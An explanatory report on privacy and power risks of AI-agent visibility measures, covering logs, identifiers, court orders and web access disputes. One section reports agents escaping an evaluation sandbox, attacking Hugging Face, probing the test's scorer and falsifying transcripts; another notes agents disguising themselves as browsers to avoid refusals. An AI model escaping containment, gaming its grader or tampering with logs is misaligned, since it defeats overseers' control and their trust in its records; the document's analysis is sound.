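# Privacy and power-concentration risks of visibility measures for AI agents

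## What visibility measures are and why they were proposed

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world towards long-term goals with little human supervision. For example, a traveller could tell an agent to arrange four days in Lisbon for under €900, then leave it to compare fares, pay for a ticket, book a room and write to the hotel about a late arrival. A chatbot that only answers a question about flights to Lisbon hardly counts as an agent.

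Visibility means information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. Visibility measures produce this information. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out three: agent identifiers, which mark an agent's actions; real-time monitoring, which checks them as they happen; and activity logs, which record them. These measures appeal to anyone who has to deal with an agent or with the damage it causes. They also carry two risks, both of which the paper discusses: a record of an agent's actions can reveal much of its user's life, and the companies and states that collect such records may gain power from them.

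### Who sees what when an agent books a trip

In the Lisbon example, the traveller is the user, the person who instructs the agent and for whom it acts. The deployer is the company that runs the agent and serves it to users. Often the deployer also developed the underlying model, but not always. Microsoft, for example, has put OpenAI's models into its own products. The airline, the hotel and the bank are service providers, which operate the outside websites, tools and systems that the agent uses. A compute provider, typically a cloud company, supplies the hardware.

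These parties see very different amounts of the agent's activity. Everything the agent reads and writes, including the budget, the passport number and the email to the hotel, passes through the deployer's systems. The airline sees only a request for a seat, and the bank sees only a payment. Chan and colleagues concentrate on deployers because a company that already handles all of this data can mark it, check it or store it without new access. A traveller who runs a downloaded model on a home computer has no deployer, so visibility would have to come through service providers or compute providers, which raises separate questions about power.

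### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a mark on an AI agent's outputs or requests that shows an agent is involved, or which one. A watermark can mark an image, and a line in the header of a web request can mark a booking. The designer has to decide which outputs carry the identifier. For example, the designer might mark a ticket purchase but not the fare search, or mark only payments above some sum.

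Another decision is who can see the identifier. The bank might receive it but not the airline, and other agents may also need it to help detect problems among groups of agents. The last decision is how specific to make it. A general identifier shows only that some agent is at work. A unique one points to this traveller's agent, so the airline can report a fault to the deployer, and an investigator, or anyone else who obtains both records, can connect the airline's record with the bank's.

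An agent card attaches more information to the identifier. It can describe the underlying system (test results, earlier incidents), the particular agent (its tools, its permissions, the goal its user set) or the people and companies behind it. From a card, the bank might learn that the agent is allowed to spend up to €900 and has passed a security test. The card could include the traveller's name or leave it out.

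Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens to flag or stop it. Because the check must be immediate, it suits clear rules such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. Chan's blog post, also titled *Visibility into AI Agents*, gives the example of flagging payments above a set amount for the user to review. If the Lisbon agent tried to spend €2,400, the deployer could pause it and ask the user. Some problems appear only across many agents, such as pricing agents changing prices together in a way that suggests collusion. A monitor would then need identifiers to tell which agents had interacted.

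Monitoring software can check an agent's action without keeping a record of it. For example, it can compare a payment with a spending cap, let it through and discard the details. Chan and colleagues compare a messaging app whose filter deletes abusive messages on the spot with one that archives every chat. When they wrote, some cloud companies already offered certain customers language models without logging, subject to live checks for abuse, although Google's version of "no logging" still kept data for 72 hours. Discarding data matters to businesses whose trade secrets pass through an agent and to anyone worried about a later leak. It does not make monitoring private, because the deployer's software still reads the user's messages and the deployer may report what it flags to the authorities.

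Activity logs are stored records of some of an agent's inputs and outputs. If an agent books a flight for the wrong month, a log can show whether the traveller mistyped the date, the airline's page was misleading, or the agent misread a correct page. Logs can also cover the agent's intermediate reasoning and use of memory, which can help explain the mistake. Some effects appear long after an agent has stopped running, so Chan and colleagues expect that certain logs would have to outlast the agent, and that investigators might have to link one agent's logs to its successor's.

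Each measure can collect more or less information. A log may hold a one-line summary, a sample of steps or every step, and versions more useful to an investigator are generally more intrusive. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more information about riskier activities, so that an agent trading on financial markets might face rules at least as strict as those for human traders. They describe their aim as providing "an array of options", take no position on how far governments should mandate the measures, and call for more research into feasibility and harms before adoption. An objection to the most intrusive version of a measure is therefore not necessarily an objection to their proposal.

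### The case for visibility

Agents can take several consequential actions without human involvement before anyone notices, and they can do so for users who could never have performed the task themselves. Testing before release is not enough, since users later connect agents to new tools and give them instructions that nobody tested. Chan and colleagues also point out that people rely on oversight when they delegate to other people. For example, employers review their staff, and shareholders have company accounts audited.

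Visibility measures were proposed to help manage five risks, including malicious use, overreliance, and delayed and diffuse harms. Criminals could have an agent carry out a whole project that once took expertise, and enforcers would need a way to find them. Institutions could come to rely on agents so heavily for legal or financial work that switching them off would be too disruptive, even after a fault appeared. Harms may also take years to emerge and be spread across many companies. For example, a hiring agent that screens and interviews applicants may be biased in a way that becomes apparent only when someone compares many companies.

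Other harms arise from several agents together. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reinforced one another's behaviour, and agents built on the same model may share a flaw. An agent may also start sub-agents, such as one for flights and another for hotels. Each adds a point of failure and may keep running after the parent is stopped.

These risks require different kinds of information. Catching a malicious user requires attribution, which means tracing an action to an agent and then to a legally responsible person. Measuring society's reliance on agents, or a bias across thousands of hirings, mostly requires anonymous statistics. Monitoring interactions and sub-agents requires links between agents, but not necessarily the user's identity. The case for visibility is therefore strong for some kinds of data and much weaker for others. The user's name, the most privacy-sensitive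 item, is essential mainly for attribution.

### What the records of the Hugging Face break-in established

In 2024 this argument was largely about the future. It was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing an internal evaluation of their hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, identified the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system but did not identify whose it was. OpenAI named its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's records were not enough to trace the agent to its operator. An identifier makes this possible only if the agent's traffic carries one, which is doubtful for agents that have slipped past their operator's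 controls.

The records on OpenAI's side allowed a much fuller investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research. Their main sources were a copy of an improvised message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

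From these the investigators established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They dated the start of the main board to 8 July and the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July. They attributed roughly 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model and 5% to the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' reasoning suggested that the aim was mainly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Much of this depended on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. These findings support Chan and colleagues' suggestion that combining several agents' logs may help people understand how the agents interact, and Chan's point in the blog post that logs of reasoning could help show why an agent malfunctioned.

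The records were incomplete, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, for much of the reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information. Logs are weaker evidence than their volume suggests if an agent can tamper with them or if only the company under scrutiny can release them.

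Monitoring worked less well than logging. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about earlier activity in the same kind of test. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, the company took the affected system offline, but the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI did not detect the later activity until 19 July, six days after the break-in had ended. Chan had warned that information reduces risk only if someone has a process for acting on it, and here the process failed at least once even though staff had the information.

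The episode does not necessarily support logging in general, because the records came from a company's own tests. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data. Records of internal tests need not contain much about private users, although some Hugging Face user credentials did pass across the message board. In the week after OpenAI's disclosure, The Decoder reported that METR had urged AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst in depth. Doing this for internal tests poses very little risk to privacy, but that does not justify a deployer storing every step an agent takes when booking a customer's holiday.

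### Later proposals and use in 2026

Two further papers by overlapping groups of authors developed the idea. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of a system, which is roughly one user's session with it. An ID consists of a unique string plus attributes such as safety documentation or past incidents, and it can also link an agent to its sub-agents. In one scenario, a user's agent starts many sub-agents to make scam calls, the telephone company stores each one's ID, and police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper concedes that tracing internet addresses might also lead police to them, but more slowly.

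An ID is of little use if anyone can forge it. The recipient needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that its stated author issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Existing cryptography can help with all three checks, but it cannot show that the author deserves trust. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and says that services should stay open to agents without them.

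*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) places IDs within a larger set of shared systems. A certificate could attest to how an agent handles sensitive data. An agent channel would give agents a separate entrance to an airline's website, which the airline could close in an emergency without shutting out human customers. An oversight layer would let someone reject an agent's action, incident reporting would let a hotel complain about an agent, and a rollback would undo a mistaken booking. The paper also proposes identity binding, which legally ties an agent to a person or company, and stresses that this identity need not be public.

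Use of these systems in 2026 is patchy, with monitoring the furthest along. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported real-time monitoring among the protections on new models that might help someone make biological weapons. Identification lags well behind. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents and found no documented practice, for 21 of them, of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Only seven publish a stable name and network addresses that a website can check, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically so that a website can verify where they came from.

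Shared standards are mostly still proposals, although China and Estonia are pursuing national schemes. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes signed headers that would give an agent's identity, its purpose and the user it represents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, still lists agent identity standards among the gaps in infrastructure.

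Deployers also have a reason not to disclose that their agents are AI. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports an experiment in which about one in five websites refused an agent that declared itself to be AI. Most of those refusals disappeared when the same agent claimed to be an ordinary browser.

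## When a record of an agent is a record of its user

Websites may refuse agents that identify themselves, but this is a fairly small drawback. Chan and colleagues worry more about surveillance. They argue that people hand over such a wide range of activities to agents that a record of what an agent did is close to a record of what its user did. Agents may also be easier to watch than people, because nearly everything they do passes through their deployers. They also worry that the deployers that hold these records, or governments that can demand them, may abuse their access.

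In 2024, the premise that people would use agents for a wide range of activities was largely a forecast. By 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggested using an agent to find flights, track a parcel with details from the user's email, compare plans in a utility account or save apartment listings. Most people probably still use agents for only a small part of their lives, but a single task can reveal a lot. New America's *AI Agents and Memory* imagines an agent that renews a driving licence and, in the process, applies for a disability permit and a fee waiver. The agent would need the user's medical records, bank statements and calendar. Wide adoption matters mainly for the larger claim that watching agents amounts to watching a society.

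The strongest part of the argument is that the record describes the user. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, compares two records of a flight search. A web tracker might record that someone visited several airline sites. An instruction to an agent might ask for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets the traveller to a job interview without their employer finding out. The browsing record contains only what the traveller did, while the instruction also contains their reasons and what they want to hide from their employer. Flanagan points out that nobody involved in the booking necessarily needs all of this.

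An agent's record can also mislead people about its user. Agents choose many of their own steps, so a log may include a visit to a clinic's website that the user never asked for. The log can also describe other people, such as a friend whose emails the agent read to find a free weekend.

### What the measures add to what deployers already see

Deployers already see everything their agents read and write, so they could misuse the details of the flight search even without any visibility measures. The fair test of a measure is how much it adds to this risk through longer storage, linking or sharing.

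A live spending check adds very little privacy risk if the software discards what it reads. An activity log adds risk because someone can search it months later. A unique identifier makes it possible to link separate records, such as an airline's and a clinic's. An agent card that states the user's goal would reveal to the airline something that only the deployer knew. Flanagan is most concerned about linking, and warns that the information that services exchange to establish trust in an agent could identify its user. A service can often check that an agent is authorized to act without learning who authorized it.

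Agents can reveal more about a person than web tracking does. Trackers and data brokers have to infer a person's purpose from scattered visits, whereas a deployer receives it in the user's own words. An ordinary browser runs on the user's device, while OpenAI's cloud browser runs on a remote computer, keeps its own cookies and signed-in sessions there, and continues working after the user has closed the laptop. New America notes that an agent must read a message in plain text to act on it, so end-to-end encryption no longer shields the message from the agent's operator. The difference from web tracking is smaller for someone who already does most things through one company's account. If someone runs an agent on a home computer, deployers gain little extra information.

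Privacy also gives users a reason to want some records. In October 2026, MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a draft list of 25 privacy risks from agents. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports the consortium's warning that agents can leak data through their tools even when the answers they show the user look secure. If the agent told the hotel about the medical condition, a log might be the traveller's only way to find out.

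### How long to keep the records

Detecting harms that appear late requires long storage. To show that a hiring agent had turned away older applicants for three years, an investigator would need records of three years of decisions. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts personal data to specified purposes (purpose limitation) and to what those purposes require (data minimisation). It also forbids keeping data in identifiable form for longer than the purposes require (storage limitation). The GDPR sets no fixed time limit, and it allows longer storage for research and statistics under safeguards, which could cover a study of hiring bias. It leaves much less room for storing every user's sessions in case a problem turns up later.

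Agents make these principles harder to apply. New America argues that a company can hardly specify its purposes in advance when an agent recombines data as a task unfolds. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts, describes a paradox of traceability, in which the logs that help to assign responsibility may themselves be a form of surveillance. It suggests different retention rules for routine interactions and for evidence that a regulator needs. The suggestion is expert judgement about research directions, and nobody has yet shown that a deployer can reliably tell the two apart while an agent is working.

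The EU's AI Act will require some logs, but the duty has not started and will not cover most consumer agents. Article 19, which activeMind.legal reproduces, applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, broadly the companies that develop them and put them on the market. High-risk systems would normally include a hiring agent but not a holiday-booking agent. Providers will have to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Organisations that use such systems will have a similar duty.

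These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The logging duty does not override the GDPR. Article 19 makes an exception for data protection law, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #18* (2024) cites a general clause in the Act that leaves the GDPR intact. Six months of logs would also be too little to reveal a bias that builds up over years.

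Agent products in 2026 leave much of the decision about keeping and using records to users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* covers a product since replaced by ChatGPT Work. Under the older product's terms, OpenAI kept chats, browsing history and screenshots until the user deleted them, then removed them within 90 days. Authorised staff and contractors could look at them to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve models. OpenAI gives no separate retention period for the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work and refers users to their general data settings.

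In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to delete a chat from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it, but says it keeps data longer from users who allow training. The policy also covers its coding agent, Claude Code, on consumer accounts. For businesses that connect to its models directly, Anthropic says in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* that it automatically deletes data within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy.

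Under consumer terms like these, how long a record lasts depends more on the user's habits than on the risk of the activity. A traveller who never deletes anything builds up a permanent history, while a fraudster can delete the chat on the day of the fraud. The record may then be gone before anyone complains.

### When a court wants the records

Stored records can reach people whom neither the user nor the deployer had in mind. The best-documented example involves ChatGPT chats rather than agent logs. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied even to chats that users had deleted, which the company normally removes within 30 days. It covered consumer accounts and many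 business customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. Customers with a "zero data retention" agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their data.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September 2025 but required it to keep those it had already preserved. In October 2025, OpenAI said that it still held some data from April to September of that year, that only a small legal and security team could access it, and that it was not giving it to anyone at that time.

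The chats that did reach the plaintiffs were older. They were 20 million consumer conversations that OpenAI sampled at random from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says the newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion. OpenAI proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports, and a district judge upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026.

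OpenAI says it complied after running a process to remove or mask personal information, and under controls that limit copying and printing of irrelevant material. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

This case suggests that the premise about abuse is too narrow. Private litigants as well as governments can obtain records, and people with no part in a dispute can have their conversations disclosed even when no one acts in bad faith. The case does not confirm the premise, because the courts considered the privacy objection and ruled disclosure lawful, and there is no sign that the plaintiffs' lawyers misused the chats. The sampled chats predate ChatGPT's agent mode, but a similar order for agent logs could cover websites visited, forms filled in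 and screenshots.

### Collecting less

The exemption for zero-retention customers supports one of Chan and colleagues' replies to the surveillance argument, that deployers can monitor agents without storing what they do. But this is becoming harder to do with the most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept the prompts and outputs of its "Mythos-class" models for 30 days, for safety purposes, on every platform that offers them. Zero-retention customers must turn retention on to use these models, including in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's support pages. A plausible safety reason for such a rule is that someone who splits a harmful project into many innocent-looking requests may get past a live check, and only comparing the requests later would reveal the project.

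Chan and colleagues propose scaling data collection to risk, so most holiday bookings would not need detailed logging. This protects privacy least where records are most intimate, because riskier tasks often produce more intimate records. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a medical agent, which needs an audit trail because it could make a catastrophic error, but that trail may be full of private details about patients.

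Chan and colleagues also mention data trusts, in which users or accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. A trust for AI travel agents' logs might approve a study of price discrimination and refuse an advertiser. This would take some decisions away from the deployer, but the deployer would still see the data while the agent runs, and a court could presumably order the trustees to disclose logs, as one ordered OpenAI to do.

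### Limiting what each party can see

Chan and colleagues propose limiting access to existing records by granularity and quantity. Granularity is the level of detail, which ranges from aggregated statistics to records without users' identities to identifiable records. Quantity is the number of records a party can access, which may be all of them, those that match an approved query, or particular records that it requests with a compelling reason. Each party should get the least detail and the fewest records that its legitimate purpose requires.

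Even aggregated statistics can expose someone, for example when two totals differ by a single user. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one user's records. A computation M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.5, one user's records can make any result at most about 1.65 times as likely. Suppose a deployer counts the users whose agents made more than 50 payments in a day. The standard method adds noise that shifts the count up or down by 2 on average, which hardly matters if the count is 12,000 but makes a count of 3 unreliable. Counting agents takes more noise because one user may run many of them. With a limit of 100 agents per user, the average error rises to 200. Each further question about the same data also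 weakens the guarantee. Differential privacy is therefore much better suited to measuring society's reliance on agents than to finding one criminal.

### A regulator's inquiry into a scam

Suppose five people report that an agent posing as their bank's fraud department persuaded them to transfer money, and that its payment requests carried an identifier. The regulator starts with the victims' messages and bank records. It then matches the identifier to an agent card, as Chan and colleagues suggest, and learns which deployer runs the agent and what the agent has permission to do. The regulator can then ask the deployer to shut the agent down without first learning the user's name.

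To judge the scale, the regulator asks how many agents directed payments to the same bank account. The deployer answers with totals, say 40 agents and two users. The regulator then gets approval for a narrow query, and the deployer releases the logs of those 40 agents without the users' names or contact details. The logs might show that a user wrote the script for the calls, or that hidden text on a web page hijacked an innocent person's agent. In the second case, the regulator may never need that person's name.

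If the logs contain evidence of deliberate fraud by one user, the regulator takes it to an independent adjudicator, such as a judge, and asks for that user's identity and the relevant records. The regulator does not get access to the same user's session about a medical appointment. Some oversight needs names from the start. Chan and colleagues cite the US derivatives regulator, which collects the identities of traders above a certain size so it can add up their holdings across accounts and brokers.

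### What these limits cannot prevent

Every step in this inquiry restrains the regulator rather than the deployer, which holds the full logs throughout and runs the searches itself. The limits also do not bind a court. OpenAI offered to search its chats and hand over only the matches, which was close to access by approved query, but the court insisted on the whole sample. Nor would the access rules protect the logs from a thief who broke into the store.

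Removing names is also weak protection for records as detailed as these. Without a name, the log of Flanagan's flight search would still contain a route, a date, a medical condition and a job interview. An employer who knew which member of staff was away that day could probably recognise the traveller. If services have stored the same identifier, they can combine their records without asking the deployer, although using a different code for each service would make this harder.

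Rules can change after data is stored. Jenkins and colleagues ask what happens when other parties repurpose surveillance meant to protect users. A government that requires a judge's approval for identifiable logs today could later drop the requirement, and the new rule could apply to every log that deployers still held.

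## How visibility requirements can strengthen companies and states

Stored records give power to anyone who can read them. Visibility requirements can also give companies and states power over which agents people may use. Chan and colleagues describe how this could happen. Suppose airlines, banks and hotels accepted only agents from deployers that some authority had certified. The traveller going to Lisbon would then have to use one of those deployers, even if it logged far more than it needed or its agents worked badly in the traveller's language.

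A state could exploit this dependence by making heavy logging a condition of certification. Deployers could exploit it through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to shape the rules in its favour. For example, established deployers might press for a rule requiring a security audit that costs a million euros, which a new competitor couldn't afford. Chan and colleagues add that heavier reliance on a few deployers would make shared faults more damaging.

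### Observing, excluding and setting conditions

This argument involves three powers: the power to observe what agents and their users do, the power to exclude an agent by turning it away or stopping it, and the power to set the conditions an agent or its deployer must meet to gain entry. A company can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a certification body could keep every small deployer out of banking without seeing any payments.

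| Measure | Observe | Exclude | Set conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Services can count agents' visits, and link them if the identifier is unique | Services can refuse all agents, or one deployer's agents | Falls to whoever decides which identifiers are valid |
| Agent card | Services and regulators learn what the card contains | Services can refuse agents that lack, say, a security test | Falls to whoever decides what a card must contain |
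| Real-time monitoring | The deployer's software reads the agent's activity | The deployer can pause or stop the agent | Falls to whoever writes the rules for stopping it |
| Activity log | The holder can search past activity in detail | None directly | Little, unless entry depends on keeping logs |
| Compute-provider oversight | The provider learns which customers run many agents | The provider can withdraw its hardware | The provider can demand proof of other measures |

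A general identifier reveals very little about a user, but it gives services a direct way to exclude agents. A measure that poses little privacy risk can therefore affect competition considerably, and privacy safeguards such as removing names from logs do not reduce that effect.

### Oversight by compute providers

Compute providers matter most for agents that have no deployer. Someone who runs thousands of agents needs a lot of hardware, and renting it from a cloud company is often cheaper than buying it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a cloud company that notices such a customer, and can tell they are running agents, might ask for proof of identifiers or logs. The company would then hold all three powers.

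Chan and colleagues warn that because a few compute providers dominate the market, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. The risk depends on how closely the providers monitor them. Cloud companies already know who their customers are and how much hardware they rent. A rule that used only this information and applied only to very large customers would not affect most people.

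But hardware use alone may not show whether a customer is running agents or a weather model. The cloud company could ask, but a criminal would lie. It could instead inspect the customer's software and network traffic, from which it might infer sensitive facts about everyone the customer serves. The warning applies much more to inspection than to asking. If the cloud company had poor security, thieves could also steal whatever it collected. This kind of oversight does not cover a traveller who runs one agent on a home computer.

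### Web Bot Auth and the list of accepted signers

To admit only certified agents, a website has to recognise them. A browser or bot normally identifies itself with a "user-agent string", text that any other program can copy. Web Bot Auth, a standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), replaces this with a cryptographic signature.

The deployer creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its website. When its agent requests a page from an airline, the agent's software signs the request with the private key and adds a header that tells the airline where to find the public key. The airline fetches the public key and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the request came from someone who holds the deployer's private key, so an impostor who copies only the deployer's name would fail the check.

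The signature doesn't have to reveal anything about the user. Like any ID, it doesn't show that its holder deserves trust, so the airline still needs a way to decide which signers to accept.

Anyone with a website can publish a key, so a two-person start-up can sign requests as validly as OpenAI can. But an airline that receives requests from hundreds of unfamiliar signers will probably want someone else to vet the signers. Cloudflare, a company that carries websites' traffic and filters out attacks, has offered to do this. Its *The age of agents* introduced "signed agents", a category for agents that act for individual users. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* describes the plan as an index of crawlers and agents that Cloudflare would verify and approve as trusted.

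Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signed requests are the right long-term foundation but objects that the design makes Cloudflare the "arbiter and on-ramp", which is good for its business and bad for an open system. Cloudflare's size makes this gatekeeping objection more serious. According to Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, roughly 20% of all websites use Cloudflare, as do over 80% of those that use a reverse proxy, a service that stands between a site and its visitors. That article is about Cloudflare blocking AI crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, but an unapproved shopping agent would face the same problem.

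In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Cloudflare replies that signing lets publishers decide for themselves which agents to allow. The protocol does leave them that choice, but many site owners probably keep the settings their supplier recommends, in which case the supplier in effect decides. Nemethi's objection is that Cloudflare holds a position it could abuse, which is not evidence that it has done so.

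A *DRAFT Charter* for the IETF's working group warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of software other than browsers. Even if a protocol doesn't require a central list, a company can still keep one and websites can rely on it. The group's standard is also at an early stage. The draft charter set a target of April 2026 for submitting a specification for approval, but on 1 September the group was still on the first working-group version of Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

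### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity is a good test of whether important services will exclude agents. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for a user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under a federal anti-hacking law (the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act) and a similar Californian law.

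Amazon argued that Perplexity's assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and that it would lead to a "degraded shopping experience", as FindLaw reports. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Amazon disputed this account of its motives, but it could lose a lot of advertising revenue, because an advertisement is worth much less if the customer's agent goes straight to the product the customer asked for. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) puts that revenue at $68 billion for the previous year, about a tenth of Amazon's total revenue.

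In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended that order and, on 4 August, threw it out. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on how Perplexity's browser, Comet, works. Comet runs on the shopper's own computer and contacts Amazon from there. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The judges concluded that the shopper was accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was only a tool. They also said that a ban would "impair consumer choice" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

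The ruling is narrow. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) stresses that it concerns a preliminary order and the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking laws, and that the judges said they were not creating a broader legal regime for agents. A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. The reasoning may not protect an agent that runs on its deployer's cloud computers, because the deployer's machine then contacts the shop.

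The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then changed its approach and filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted.

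Amazon had begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, the evening before. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see passwords. TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

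These events support the premise that important services will turn agents away, but they fit the rest of Chan and colleagues' argument less well. Amazon blocked Muse while complaining that Muse did not identify itself, so services can exclude agents without identifiers, although identifiers make it easier. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves but also wants the right to refuse those that do, so the right certificate would not guarantee a deployer entry. Meta, Google and OpenAI are among the largest deployers, and their size has not persuaded Amazon to welcome their agents. The shop holds the power to exclude in this dispute, and a captive market for a few certified deployers remains a prediction.

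Disputes like this give deployers one more reason to pass their agents off as ordinary browsers instead of adopting Web Bot Auth.

### When a website should be able to refuse

Websites do need a way to refuse agents. A badly designed agent could overload a small hotel's server with thousands of price requests, and a criminal's agent could try stolen passwords. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter lists managing resources and preventing impersonation among the reasons for authenticating bots. Signatures can also widen access, because a hotel that cannot tell a well-behaved agent from an impostor may block both.

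The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, agrees that server operators need the power to fend off attacks but expects them to claim too much of it. The reason for a refusal therefore matters. A cap on requests per minute protects the hotel's server and can apply equally to every agent, whereas a ban on agents that compare prices protects the hotel from competition.

The same signature makes both kinds of refusal easier, and a company can give a security reason for a commercial decision. Amazon's complaints about Muse may be sincere and also protect its advertising. A court or competition regulator would have to examine the refusal to determine the motive, because a technical standard can only establish who sent the request.

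### How weak visibility also concentrates power

A lack of visibility can also give companies power. Suppose a deployer's travel agents favour hotels that pay the deployer a commission. Each traveller sees one booking and each hotel sees only its own guests, so only the deployer can see the pattern unless outsiders can examine its records. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could subtly benefit their developers in this way, much as large online platforms favour their own products.

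Chan and colleagues compare visibility measures with the public records and freedom-of-information requests that let citizens monitor officials, which reduce the power of those officials. Requiring deployers to publish which hotels their agents choose would likewise reduce deployers' power, but requiring them to store every customer's conversations would let them observe more about their customers, even if the rule were meant to hold deployers accountable. Choosing a visibility measure therefore partly means choosing who can observe whom. METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face only because OpenAI gave METR's investigators access.

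Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar make a related argument in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025). They distinguish "platform agents", which large technology companies control, from "agent advocates", which serve the interests of the users who control them. They expect platform agents to increase surveillance, make it harder for users to leave a platform and entrench the companies that already dominate search, communication and commerce. To prevent this, they call for public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own, open standards for safety and for connecting agents to services, and market rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors.

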